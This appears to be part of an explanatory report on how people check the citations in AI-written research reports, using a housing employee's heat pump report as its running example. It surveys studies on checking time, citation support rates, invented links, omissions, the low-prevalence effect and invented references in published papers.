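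**Finding the claim** means working out what the claim is and which source it relies on. The software in *DEER* (2025) traces an uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on and checks it against their sources. If the housing employee reads "the same limit applies to flats" in the heat pump report, she has to reread the earlier text herself to find which limit is meant and where it came from.

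**Opening the source** is quick if the link works. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that correctly gave $35 billion as the price of a company takeover but cited a page the researchers could not find. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. They also had to check other sources to confirm the price.

Finding a cited passage is harder when the AI system has paraphrased it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs annotators to search with Ctrl+F and try different wordings.

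**Judging whether a source supports a claim** can be as simple as comparing two dates. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report said the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the timetable on the cited government page gave the date as 3 November. Other comparisons are less clear. Human checkers in *VERISCORE* (2024) sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a name. In other cases, the claim was long and complicated, the evidence supported it only indirectly, or the checkers differed over whether "could" in the source supported "can" in the claim.

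Resolving doubt about a claim may require a new search. *Althea* (2026) allowed people 10 to 15 minutes to fact-check a single claim with ordinary web tools, which suggests what the researchers thought reasonable but doesn't measure how long people needed. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a single difficult claim could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across technical papers.

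Judging a passage may take longer than finding it. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), people answered questions about inconsistencies in scientific papers. Their median time was 145 seconds when they were given the relevant passages and 169 seconds when they had to use the whole paper, only 24 seconds more. But everyone did the whole-paper questions last, after some practice, so the real difference may be larger.

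Volunteers' fact-checking times in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) fell into two clusters, probably because some claims were easy and others needed a proper investigation. An average doesn't show this difference. People were also poor at judging how difficult a check had been. A reader therefore can't easily predict how many claims she can check in an hour.

### Four minutes per verdict

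Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) report the four-minute figure in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*. They wrote an article about the film industry based on a dataset of 1,724 films and planted six claims in it. Three were true, two were misleading, and one could not be confirmed or refuted with the data. They asked 22 people to check whichever claims in the article seemed worth checking. Participants had the dataset and four tools in a panel next to the article: an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table they could sort and filter, and a chart builder.

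Participants reached an average of 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. This counts the whole session, including time spent reading the article and highlighting claims they never reached a verdict on. Speeds varied widely. One person reached 11 verdicts in 26 minutes (2.4 minutes each), while another reached four in 27 minutes (6.8 minutes each).

Four minutes could be too low for the housing employee, because participants already had the right dataset and tools for analyzing it, so they never had to deal with a dead link or work out which of several sources supported a claim. It could also be too high, because the researchers asked participants to think aloud and told them that speed didn't matter. Checking a statistic against a dataset also often takes a calculation, whereas the employee may only need to read a grant limit off a page.

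Participants spent some of the time confirming answers they already had. They switched between tools 289 times while checking 131 claims, mainly for reassurance. In 55 cases they opened the chart builder after the automatic check had finished. Using a second tool was sensible, because the automatic check agreed with the researchers in only 12 of 29 verdicts on the misleading claims.

The participants did only a little better themselves. They agreed with the researchers on 42 of 45 verdicts about true claims but only 15 of 29 about misleading ones, which puts d, the chance of detecting an error after opening the source, at about 0.5. This estimate is rough because it rests on two misleading claims, one of which accounted for most of the mistakes. In that claim, dramas were correctly described as having the highest average rating, but this was given as evidence that audiences prefer serious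 stories. A wrong number would probably have been easier to spot. Participants rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average, so it gave little warning of these mistakes.

In *FEVEROUS* (2021), annotators took 165 seconds on average to verify a claim against Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues report that checking 944 claims from 20 deep research reports took more than 400 hours of expert time, or at least 25 minutes per claim.

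The 25 minutes cover several rounds of checking. In the main part of the dataset, the first round took about 65 per cent of the experts' time, so a single pass would take roughly 17 minutes per claim if the same was true of the rest. The experts also went beyond checking sources and compared each claim with the wider scientific literature. Even so, PhD students working in their own fields judged only 60.8 per cent of hidden test claims correctly in the first round. Most of those claims contained errors that the researchers had planted.

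### Full sources, passages and AI explanations

A tool that finds the relevant passage can save time without making people much less accurate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from Australia's national science agency, tested this with 162 people. Participants judged AI answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30 per cent of the answers wrong.

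Participants were randomly divided into three equal groups. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
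| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

(The times cover only answers that participants judged correctly.)

The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Accepting a right answer adds equally to accuracy and acceptance, so it cancels out when we subtract acceptance from accuracy. The difference is 0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w, or 0.3 − 0.6w. With AI explanations, it was 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so w was about 0.6 and people caught about 40 per cent of the wrong answers.

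The overall accuracy figures obscure this problem because most of the answers were right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored 70 per cent. People with explanations were more accurate on right answers, which made up for much of what they lost by accepting wrong ones. The overall figures therefore differ by only five percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance. When Irons and colleagues compared the groups on wrong answers alone, people with explanations did significantly worse than the other two groups.

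Passages gave the best results for the time spent. At these speeds, and with 30 per cent of answers wrong, an hour of checking would produce roughly the following:

| | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 79 | 17 | 6 |
| Passages | 109 | 26 | 6 |
| AI explanation | 142 | 17 | 25 |

A reader given explanations would get through almost twice as many answers as with the full article but catch no more errors. She would also accept about four times as many errors and believe she had checked them.

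People who saw the passages rejected more of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough evidence. For simple answers, such as a location, the type of help made no reliable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

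The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the researchers asked the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Some explanations still identified a wrong answer as wrong. The experiment shows that people can rely too heavily on a confident explanation when they can't see the source. An AI asked to look for errors might have helped them more, so the experiment doesn't rule out useful AI checkers.

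All of these checks took less than a minute, partly because the articles were short, written for the general public and one click away. Each article was also used for five answers. The sources in a report with sixty links would rarely be so easy to check.

Other tools can save time by doing part of the checking while leaving the judgment to a person. *Scrutinizer* (2020) suggests database queries that experts can accept or correct. Experts using it checked statistical claims in less than half the time they needed for equally complex claims without it.

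Tools that give a verdict save less time if people also check the verdict. Eleven people tried *RefVerifier* (2026), which looks for evidence in a paper's references and judges whether it supports a claim. Most said they would re-check a "Not Supported" verdict, and they were also reluctant to accept a "Support" verdict without review. Given the experiment with explanations, that caution seems wise, but it means repeating much of the checking.

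Easier checking can also lead people to check more instead of finishing sooner. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals had 20 minutes to edit a script with an AI assistant. In one version, colored underlines showed how closely quotes matched the source, and clicking a quote opened the source at the right place. Participants kept sources open for an average of 192 seconds with this version and 105 seconds with a plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. With either version, these participants, who had a script to finish, spent less time on sources in total than Nguyen-Truong and colleagues' participants spent on one verdict.

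### Sixty claims, six of them wrong

Suppose the housing employee's report has sixty cited claims and six of them are wrong. That is fairly optimistic, since Onweller and colleagues found that sources supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited claims from leading models. How long she would take to check all sixty depends heavily on which study's pace she matches.

| Pace | Time per claim | Time for 60 claims |
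|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues, with passages | 33 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Irons and colleagues, with full articles | 46 seconds | 46 minutes |
| *FEVEROUS* | 165 seconds | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Nguyen-Truong and colleagues | 4 minutes | 4 hours |
| Huang and colleagues, all rounds | 25 minutes | 25 hours |

Four hours seems a reasonable middle estimate. That is twelve times as long as the AI system took to write the report, and her manager wants the report that afternoon. Her checking may also get worse as she goes on. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse later in the session.

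She could check a random sample instead. If she picks ten claims, the chance that all ten are right is

(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.32

If six of a report's 60 claims are wrong, a reader who spends 40 minutes checking ten at random has about a 68 per cent chance of including at least one wrong claim. On average, though, her sample will contain only one of the six errors (10 × 6/60 = 1).

| Claims checked | Time | Chance of including an error | Average number of errors included |
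|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 42% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 68% | 1 |
| 20 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 92% | 2 |
| 30 | 2 hours | 99% | 3 |
| 60 | 4 hours | 100% | 6 |

The reader's chance of finding at least one error rises quickly at first, but the number of errors she can fix rises only in proportion to the time she spends checking. After checking 20 claims, she would almost certainly have found an error, but on average four of the report's six errors would remain.

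These figures assume that she recognizes every error she looks at. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding at least one error in a sample of ten falls from 68 to about 41 per cent, and she finds 0.5 errors on average. She would then pass a report with six errors more than half the time.

If she finds an error, she has to decide what to do about the other fifty claims. One error in ten suggests about five more among them, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. She could check them all, which would take another three hours and twenty minutes, discard the report, or send it on with a warning. If she fixed only the error she found and forwarded the report as if she had checked all of it, she would be ignoring the sample's evidence of errors in the rest.

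### When a check is worth the time

A simple rule for deciding whether to check a claim is to compare the expected benefit with the cost. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that the claim is wrong.
- d is the chance that the reader will detect the error if she checks.
- L is the loss she avoids by detecting it.
- c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the housing employee's time costs £30 an hour, so a four-minute check costs £2. Suppose also that one claim in ten is wrong (p = 0.1) and that she detects half of the errors she checks (d = 0.5). If a wrong grant limit would cost the association £1,000, checking it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £50, far more than £2. If an error in a background fact about the history of heat pumps would cost £5, checking that fact is worth only 25p.

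The rule assumes that she corrects every error she detects and never rejects a correct claim, but people who saw passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment rejected about one right answer in six. It also treats each claim separately, even though finding one error is evidence about the rest of the report, and once she has a source open, the next claim from it takes less time to check.

The rule predicts that people will check less as AI systems make fewer mistakes. With the same values for c and d, the loss that would justify a check rises as errors become rarer:

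| Chance that a claim is wrong | Checking pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | £40 |
| 1% | £400 |
| 0.1% | £4,000 |

Readers who check less can still end up with fewer errors if the report is more accurate. If a reader spends four hours checking all sixty claims in a report with six errors and catches half the errors, three remain. If a better system averages 0.6 errors per report, she could skip the checking, save the four hours, and still have fewer errors on average.

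She decides which claims to check based on the error rate she believes, which may be wrong. If she thinks 1 per cent of claims are wrong when the real figure is 10 per cent, she will skip checks on claims with up to £400 at stake. Some of those checks would cost £2 and be worth almost £20. Because she checks fewer claims, she will also take longer to discover that her estimate is too low.

The rule also predicts too little checking when someone else bears the loss. A wrong grant limit might cost the housing association £1,000 but leave the employee with only an awkward conversation, which she would pay £30 to avoid. The check is worth £50 to the association but only 0.1 × 0.5 × £30 = £1.50 to her, which is less than the £2 it costs her. She could therefore skip it because she applied the rule correctly, not because she is lazy or bad at arithmetic.

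The cost to her may also be much higher than £2, because four minutes matter more when a report is due in an hour. Time is a common complaint even among people whose job includes checking. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that 178 of 203 peer reviewers named it as a difficulty. Her manager could make checking more worthwhile by setting aside time for it and saying which figures the budget depends on.

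### Checking only the claims that matter

One could object that nobody needs to check sixty claims, because most of them don't affect any decision. On this view, a reader who opens only a few sources may be using her time well, and a low rate of checking is weak evidence of how much harm undetected errors cause.

The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that an error in any of ten claims in the report would cost £1,000 and an error in any of the other fifty would cost £20. With one claim in ten wrong, the expected loss from the whole report is £1,100 (10 × 0.1 × £1,000 + 50 × 0.1 × £20). If the housing employee detects half of the errors she looks at, her options compare as follows:

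| What she checks | Time | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at random | 40 minutes | about £92 |
| The ten important claims | 40 minutes | £500 |
| All sixty claims | 4 hours | £550 |

Checking the ten important claims finds half an error on average, the same as checking ten at random, but it avoids more than five times the loss. Checking the remaining fifty would take another three hours and twenty minutes, or £100 of her time, and avoid a further £50 of loss, so she should stop after the first ten.

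Huang and colleagues used a similar method to decide which claims their experts should check. They graded each claim from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the report's main argument). In their example, 40 per cent of the checks go to claims graded 5, 35 per cent to those graded 4 and none to those graded 1. Within each grade, they favored claims that an AI checker had already marked as doubtful. The method raises both L and p for the claims the experts check. The researchers said that checking every claim was infeasible, but they did not test how much loss their method avoids compared with random checking.

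Software can help readers choose which quotes to check. When Xu and colleagues' participants saw colored underlines showing the software's confidence in quotes, they pointed at low-confidence quotes more than three times as often as at high-confidence ones. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotes with a low or medium score and found that 79 were incorrect. They did not review the other quotes, so it is unclear how many errors the software missed. The software checked only how well a quote's wording matched the documents, so it would not have flagged an accurate quote used to support the wrong conclusion.

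Selective checking has some weaknesses. The most important error may be an omission, which won't appear on any list of claims to check. For example, the report may leave out a condition that makes the grant unavailable to housing associations. The reader may also not know what the report will be used for, and her manager could copy a sentence she regards as background into a funding application.

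She also can't judge how reliable the rest of the report is from claims she selected. She will probably find more errors than average if she picks suspicious-looking claims, and may find fewer if she picks simple figures. To assess the whole report, she would also need to check some claims at random. With forty minutes, she might check the eight claims that matter most and two others at random, although two random checks are likely to catch errors only if the report is very unreliable.

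The larger problem is that people don't necessarily choose claims this way. The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed considered what they would use a claim for, but they mostly noticed problems in subjects they already knew. Similarly, the housing employee might check the grant limit because she remembers last year's figure, but skip a new rule about certified installers because she has never heard of it. If the report misstates that rule, the association could lose the whole grant.

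## Which errors a reader who checks can find

A reader who opens the source for a wrong claim may still miss the mistake, because some errors can't be seen on the page. A dead link takes one click to find, but if the report leaves out a condition, the pages it cites may not mention it either.

The errors that are easiest to find also seem to be less common. In one test of leading AI models, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of citations led to a page on the right subject. But the cited page supported the claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

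### Five faults and what exposes them

| Fault | Example in the heat pump report | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or invented link | The link for the grant limit opens an error page | A click |
| Source on another subject | The link opens a page about solar panels | A click and a glance at the page |
| Relevant source that does not support the claim | The page is about heat pump grants but gives a different limit, or none | Reading the passage |
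| Source that supports the claim but is wrong | The page gives last year's limit | Wider research or knowledge of the subject |
| Omission | The report leaves out a condition that excludes housing associations | Wider research or knowledge of the subject |

Some cases take more work than the table suggests. A reader can confirm that a source supports a claim by finding one matching sentence, but she may have to search all of a long PDF to show that it does not. A careful reader may come across an omitted condition if it is in the paragraph after the cited one, but if it is in a regulation that the AI never cited, she will find it only through her own research.

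A bad citation doesn't prove that the claim is false. If the link cited for a grant limit is dead, for example, the limit may still be right, but the reader has to find another source to confirm it.

### Links that do not open

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten AI models and research agents. Between 5 and 18 per cent did not open. At those rates, a report with sixty links would have 3 to 11 that don't open.

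A reader can't tell from an error page whether the site removed the page or the AI invented the address. The difference matters because a removed page may once have supported the claim. Callison-Burch looked for the addresses in the Wayback Machine and found no record of 3 to 13 per cent of all links, so those pages had probably never existed. For some models, every failed link was invented, while others had cited many real pages that had since disappeared. Deep research agents gave more links per question than models with a search tool, and also invented a higher share of them.

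Software can find dead links without a reader's help. When Callison-Burch gave models a tool for testing their own links, the share that failed fell below 1 per cent, though how much it fell depended on how well the model used the tool. If AI companies adopt such tools, readers will meet fewer dead links, and a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones that readers can't find by clicking.

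### Sources that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models: eleven from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three open models, which anyone can download. Each model wrote cited reports on questions from a set of 130, using a web search tool. Software then put every citation through three tests:

- **Link Works** asks whether a program can fetch the page. Error messages, timeouts, paywalls and blocked access all count as failures.
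- **Relevant Content** asks whether the page covers the same topic as the claim. An AI judge decides after reading up to 5,000 characters of the page.
- **Fact Check** asks whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. An AI judge fails the citation if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't contain it, or if the judge is uncertain.

Despite its name, Fact Check measures citation support, not whether the claim is true.

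Subtracting each score from the one before it gives a rough count of each fault, assuming citations that fail an easy test also fail the harder ones.

| Per 100 citations | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link does not work | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Page is on another subject | 3 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Page is relevant but does not support the claim | 19 | 46 | 32 | 49 |
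| Page supports the claim | 77 | 48 | 49 | 39 |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

A reader who opened every link and glanced at the page would find only the faults in the first two rows. By the same calculation, those faults make up between 12 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 37 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of a model's faulty citations across the eleven commercial models. She might also end up more confident than she should be, because nearly every link would have opened a page on the right subject. Onweller and colleagues warn of this "false sense of trust".

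The three open models did worse. They produced a cited report for only 17 to 40 per cent of the questions, and the sources supported 24 to 51 per cent of the claims in those reports.

These percentages depend on the AI judge. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Huang and colleagues found that automatic checkers make many mistakes on claims from deep research reports. Their own checker judged 83.4 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 58.5 per cent at most for older fact-checking programs, partly because the evidence for a claim is often spread across a document. The older programs tend to label a claim unsupported when they can't find the evidence, while general research agents tend to accept a source that is only on the same topic.

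The judge's mistakes in both directions don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose sources support 60 per cent of a model's claims, and the judge wrongly fails 20 per cent of the supported claims and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the others. The model would score 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) instead of 60 per cent. Errors of this size would change the ranking of some models, but they could not explain why GPT-5.4 scored 94 per cent for relevance and 48 per cent for support. The companies have released newer models since the test, and these may do better.

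### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues found that an AI system cited its sources less accurately when it was allowed more tool calls. A tool call is one use of a tool such as web search. The table shows the share of claims that the cited source supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
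| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The reported average fall in score of about 42 per cent is actually 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28 per cent.

The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent, so a reader who only opened the links would have seen no sign of the decline.

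Onweller and colleagues think that models with more pages to combine mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the experiment did not keep the claims the same, and a model that has read more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The results come from only two models. The level of support also seems to depend heavily on the questions or settings, since GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent in the main test, higher than in any part of this experiment with ten or more calls.

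A report based on two searches might have more accurate citations, but it would probably leave more out. The three tests don't measure omissions, so the housing employee shouldn't conclude from them that she wants such a report.

### When a different source supports the claim

When a claim fails Fact Check, another source listed in the same report may still support it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing every statement in an answer with every listed source, whether or not the statement cited it. The results were recorded in two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other which sources support it.

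In their example, an answer has seven citations, four of which lead to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4 out of 7. The second grid contains ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its citation thoroughness is 4 out of 10. Only one of the six statements relevant to the question has no support from any listed source. A reader who checked the three bad citations might therefore suspect three false claims, although the AI had sometimes only linked a supported claim to the wrong page.

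The other measures are the share of statements relevant to the question, the share of listed sources the answer never cites, and the share of sources needed to support everything the answer says. Two more apply to debate questions. An answer is one-sided if it does not include points both for and against, and overconfident if it is one-sided and written in a very confident tone.

The researchers asked nine public systems 303 questions, 168 on debated subjects and 135 from experts. The table gives results for five deep research tools as they worked on 27 August 2025.

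| Deep research tool | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no supporting source | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 13% | 55% |
| You.com | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini | 50% | 54% | 80% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40 per cent, which conflicts with the 50 per cent in its own table.)

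Perplexity's citations were accurate 58 per cent of the time, but the sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. This may be because citation accuracy covers the whole answer, whereas the measure of support covers only statements that address the question. The judge considered only 22.5 per cent of Perplexity's statements relevant, so most of the accurate citations may belong to the irrelevant ones.

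An AI judge made these comparisons too. On a test set of 100, its decisions correlated with people's at 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Venkit and colleagues call this moderate. They also left out roughly 15 per cent of the pages because their software couldn't read them. The results are better evidence that the tools differed greatly than of any one tool's exact rate. The companies have also had more than a year to change the tools since.

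### Sources that are wrong themselves

These audits check only whether a claim matches its source, so they can't show how often an AI system accurately repeats a source's mistake. The sources may also themselves be AI-generated. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classed 3,056 of these (16 per cent) as AI-generated.

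Such pages made up 27.8 per cent of Copilot's sources, 14.7 per cent of Gemini's, 9.4 per cent of Perplexity's and 7.3 per cent of ChatGPT's. These shares aren't directly comparable with the overall 16 per cent, because Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated them from all the pages each system cited, including pages they couldn't read.

The true share is probably higher than 16 per cent. In the researchers' tests, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31 per cent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23 per cent (0.16 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.23).

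A language model can invent details in a page it generates, and a second AI system may then cite that page as evidence. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, though, and a human-written page can be years out of date.

The website's name is a weak clue to whether a page is AI-generated. The 25 most frequently cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, accounted for only 2.9 per cent of the AI-generated pages. The rest were on less prominent sites, many of which the systems cited only once. If the housing employee finds that the grant limit comes from a site she has never heard of, she could look for the limit on the grant agency's own website. Finding the same figure on another unfamiliar site would help less, because both sites may have copied the same error.

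### Omissions

An omission is hard to find because there is no sentence to doubt and no link to open. In *DeepTRACE*, even GPT-5's deep research tool left out one side of the debate in 55 per cent of its answers, which gives some idea of how common omissions are, at least on debated subjects. A reader who knows that a subject is controversial can notice that only one side appears, but she has no similar clue when a summary of a grant leaves out a condition.

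Medical research gives more direct evidence, because researchers can compare an AI text with a patient's record or a recorded consultation. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences in a study of AI-written medical notes. The clinicians found invented content at a rate of 1.47 per cent and omissions at 3.45 per cent. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented content, though they could report only the omissions they noticed.

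*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* also found that AI note-taking tools left things out more often than they made things up. The most common omissions were the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had described. A doctor who knows this can check for those omissions, but someone reading a report on an unfamiliar subject may not know what is usually missing.

AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not test human readers or count false alarms, so the experiment shows only that several AI checkers can all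 miss the same omission.

A reader can find omissions more easily if she lists what a complete answer should contain before reading the report, then looks for each item. *DEER* used lists that experts wrote for each research question, because people and AI judges without specialist knowledge may overlook errors and omissions. Adding the lists raised the correlation between AI judges' scores and experts' scores from 0.62 to 0.75. The study does not show that the lists help human readers as much, and the housing employee may not know enough about heat pump grants to write a good one.

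Another approach is to show readers which parts of the sources a summary has used. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes software that arranges the source documents by topic on the screen and marks the areas that matter for the summary, so that readers can see what the summary may have underrepresented. In a user study, people checked summaries better with this tool than with citations and ordinary access to the sources. But the tool can only show what a summary leaves out or underrepresents from the documents the software has, so the regulation won't appear on the screen if the AI never found it.

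### How many errors people miss with the source in front of them

In the experiments on checking time, readers missed about a fifth to a half of the errors even with the right source in front of them.

Clinicians checking AI drafts against a record might do better, because they know the subject and often the patient. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software, an older technology, from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But those errors may be easier to spot, because speech recognition often produces wrong words that don't fit the sentence, whereas a language model can write a wrong sentence that reads well. The paper also reports that serious errors persist in simulated consultations and that omissions may be especially hard to identify.

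The differences between a summary and its source can be small. One of the AI summaries that the ten physicians used described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated record that correctly reported that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug but gave the wrong reason. The summary attributed the increase to the patient's worsening condition. According to the record, the doctor had increased the drug because the patient tolerated it, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. A clinician found the mistake by going back to the full record.

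Clinicians in the second study noticed 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries. We can't turn this into a miss rate, because the researchers had not planted the errors and so did not know how many there were. We can't calculate a miss rate from the physicians' comments on their patients' summaries either, for the same reason.

Comparing the errors that two people mark in the same text gives a rough idea of what people miss. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people checked AI summaries, and in the longer ones, one marked 176 errors and the other marked 154. Even under the more lenient of two ways of counting matches, the first person marked only 38 per cent of the second's errors, and the second marked 31 per cent of the first's.

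If every mark was a real error and the two people worked independently, those percentages also estimate the share of all errors that each person found. Together they would have found about 57 per cent (1 − 0.62 × 0.69 ≈ 0.57). But they may have disagreed about what counts as an error, which would mean they missed fewer than this suggests. If both tended to notice the same obvious errors, they missed more.

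Earlier work on GPT-3, a 2020 language model, found a similar pattern. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) describes a single human annotator as a "high precision, low recall judge", meaning that most of what the person marks really is an error, but the person misses many others. GPT-3's mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models, so the study is weak evidence of how many errors people miss today. If the same pattern holds for the housing employee's manager and she corrects three errors, those were probably real, but the report may still contain several more.

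### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. The last column gives the calculated number of targets they would miss in 1,000 images.

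| Images that contain a target | Targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The effect also occurs among professionals. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports a study in which researchers slipped extra cases into the normal work of a practice with 14 radiologists, after which about 1 per cent of the scans showed cancer. None of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. They missed a larger share of the cancers than six of them did in a laboratory session where cancer was common. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport screeners and drivers also show the effect.

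One explanation is that people get used to answering that no target is present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that this habit can make them answer too quickly and miss a target, though it accounts for the effect only in some circumstances. Someone who has just found twenty claims that match their sources might likewise read the twenty-first passage less carefully.

Older experiments found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A web page also stays in view until the reader moves on, so screening is the closer comparison for source checking.

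The comparison is still loose. A limited search found no experiment that tested the low-prevalence effect on people checking text against a source. Someone looking for a tumor scans an image for something that may be anywhere in it, while a reader checking a claim already knows which fact she is looking for. Having a specific question might protect her from the effect, but it might also make her stop reading as soon as she sees the right number, before she reaches the condition attached to it.

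If the effect applies to text, experiments with planted errors overstate how well readers would find errors in a mostly accurate report. In the experiments on checking time, about a third of the claims were wrong or misleading. Errors are far less common in some real texts, such as the medical notes in which 1.47 per cent of sentences contained invented content. But the effect would matter less for finding unsupported claims in today's deep research reports, since Onweller and colleagues found that such claims were not rare.

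The table also shows that fewer errors can remain in the final text even when the miss rate is higher. If claims behaved like the images, a reader who checked 1,000 of them would leave 16 errors when 10 per cent were wrong and 3 when 1 per cent were wrong. But the chance that a check finds an error would fall twelvefold, from 8.4 per cent (0.10 × 0.84) to 0.7 per cent (0.01 × 0.70), while the share of wrong claims fell tenfold.

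A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask 200 people to check 100 claims each against their sources. Half would get 30 wrong claims among their 100, and the rest would get only one. The second group would see 100 wrong claims in total, enough to detect a large difference between the groups in the share of wrong claims they missed.

Remedies from visual search research have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting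 test cases with known answers was no better than having two people screen each image. For the heat pump report, the equivalent of a second screener would be a colleague who checks the same claims separately, which would double the time spent checking.

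## How unchecked errors reach other people

When the housing employee forwards her report, any error she missed goes to her manager, who may copy it into a budget that other people use. Each of them could catch the error, but each also sees a text that someone else has apparently approved. The best evidence of how such errors spread comes from published research, court filings and government reports, because outsiders can read these documents and sometimes find the mistakes. Most of the known errors are invented references, which a chatbot can produce without searching the web, so they are not a sample of the errors in cited AI summaries.

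### Invented references in published papers

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked for invalid references in 56,381 papers published by eight leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The team's software extracted about 2.2 million references and searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web. It flagged a reference if the closest title it found was less than 90 per cent similar to the cited one, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title.

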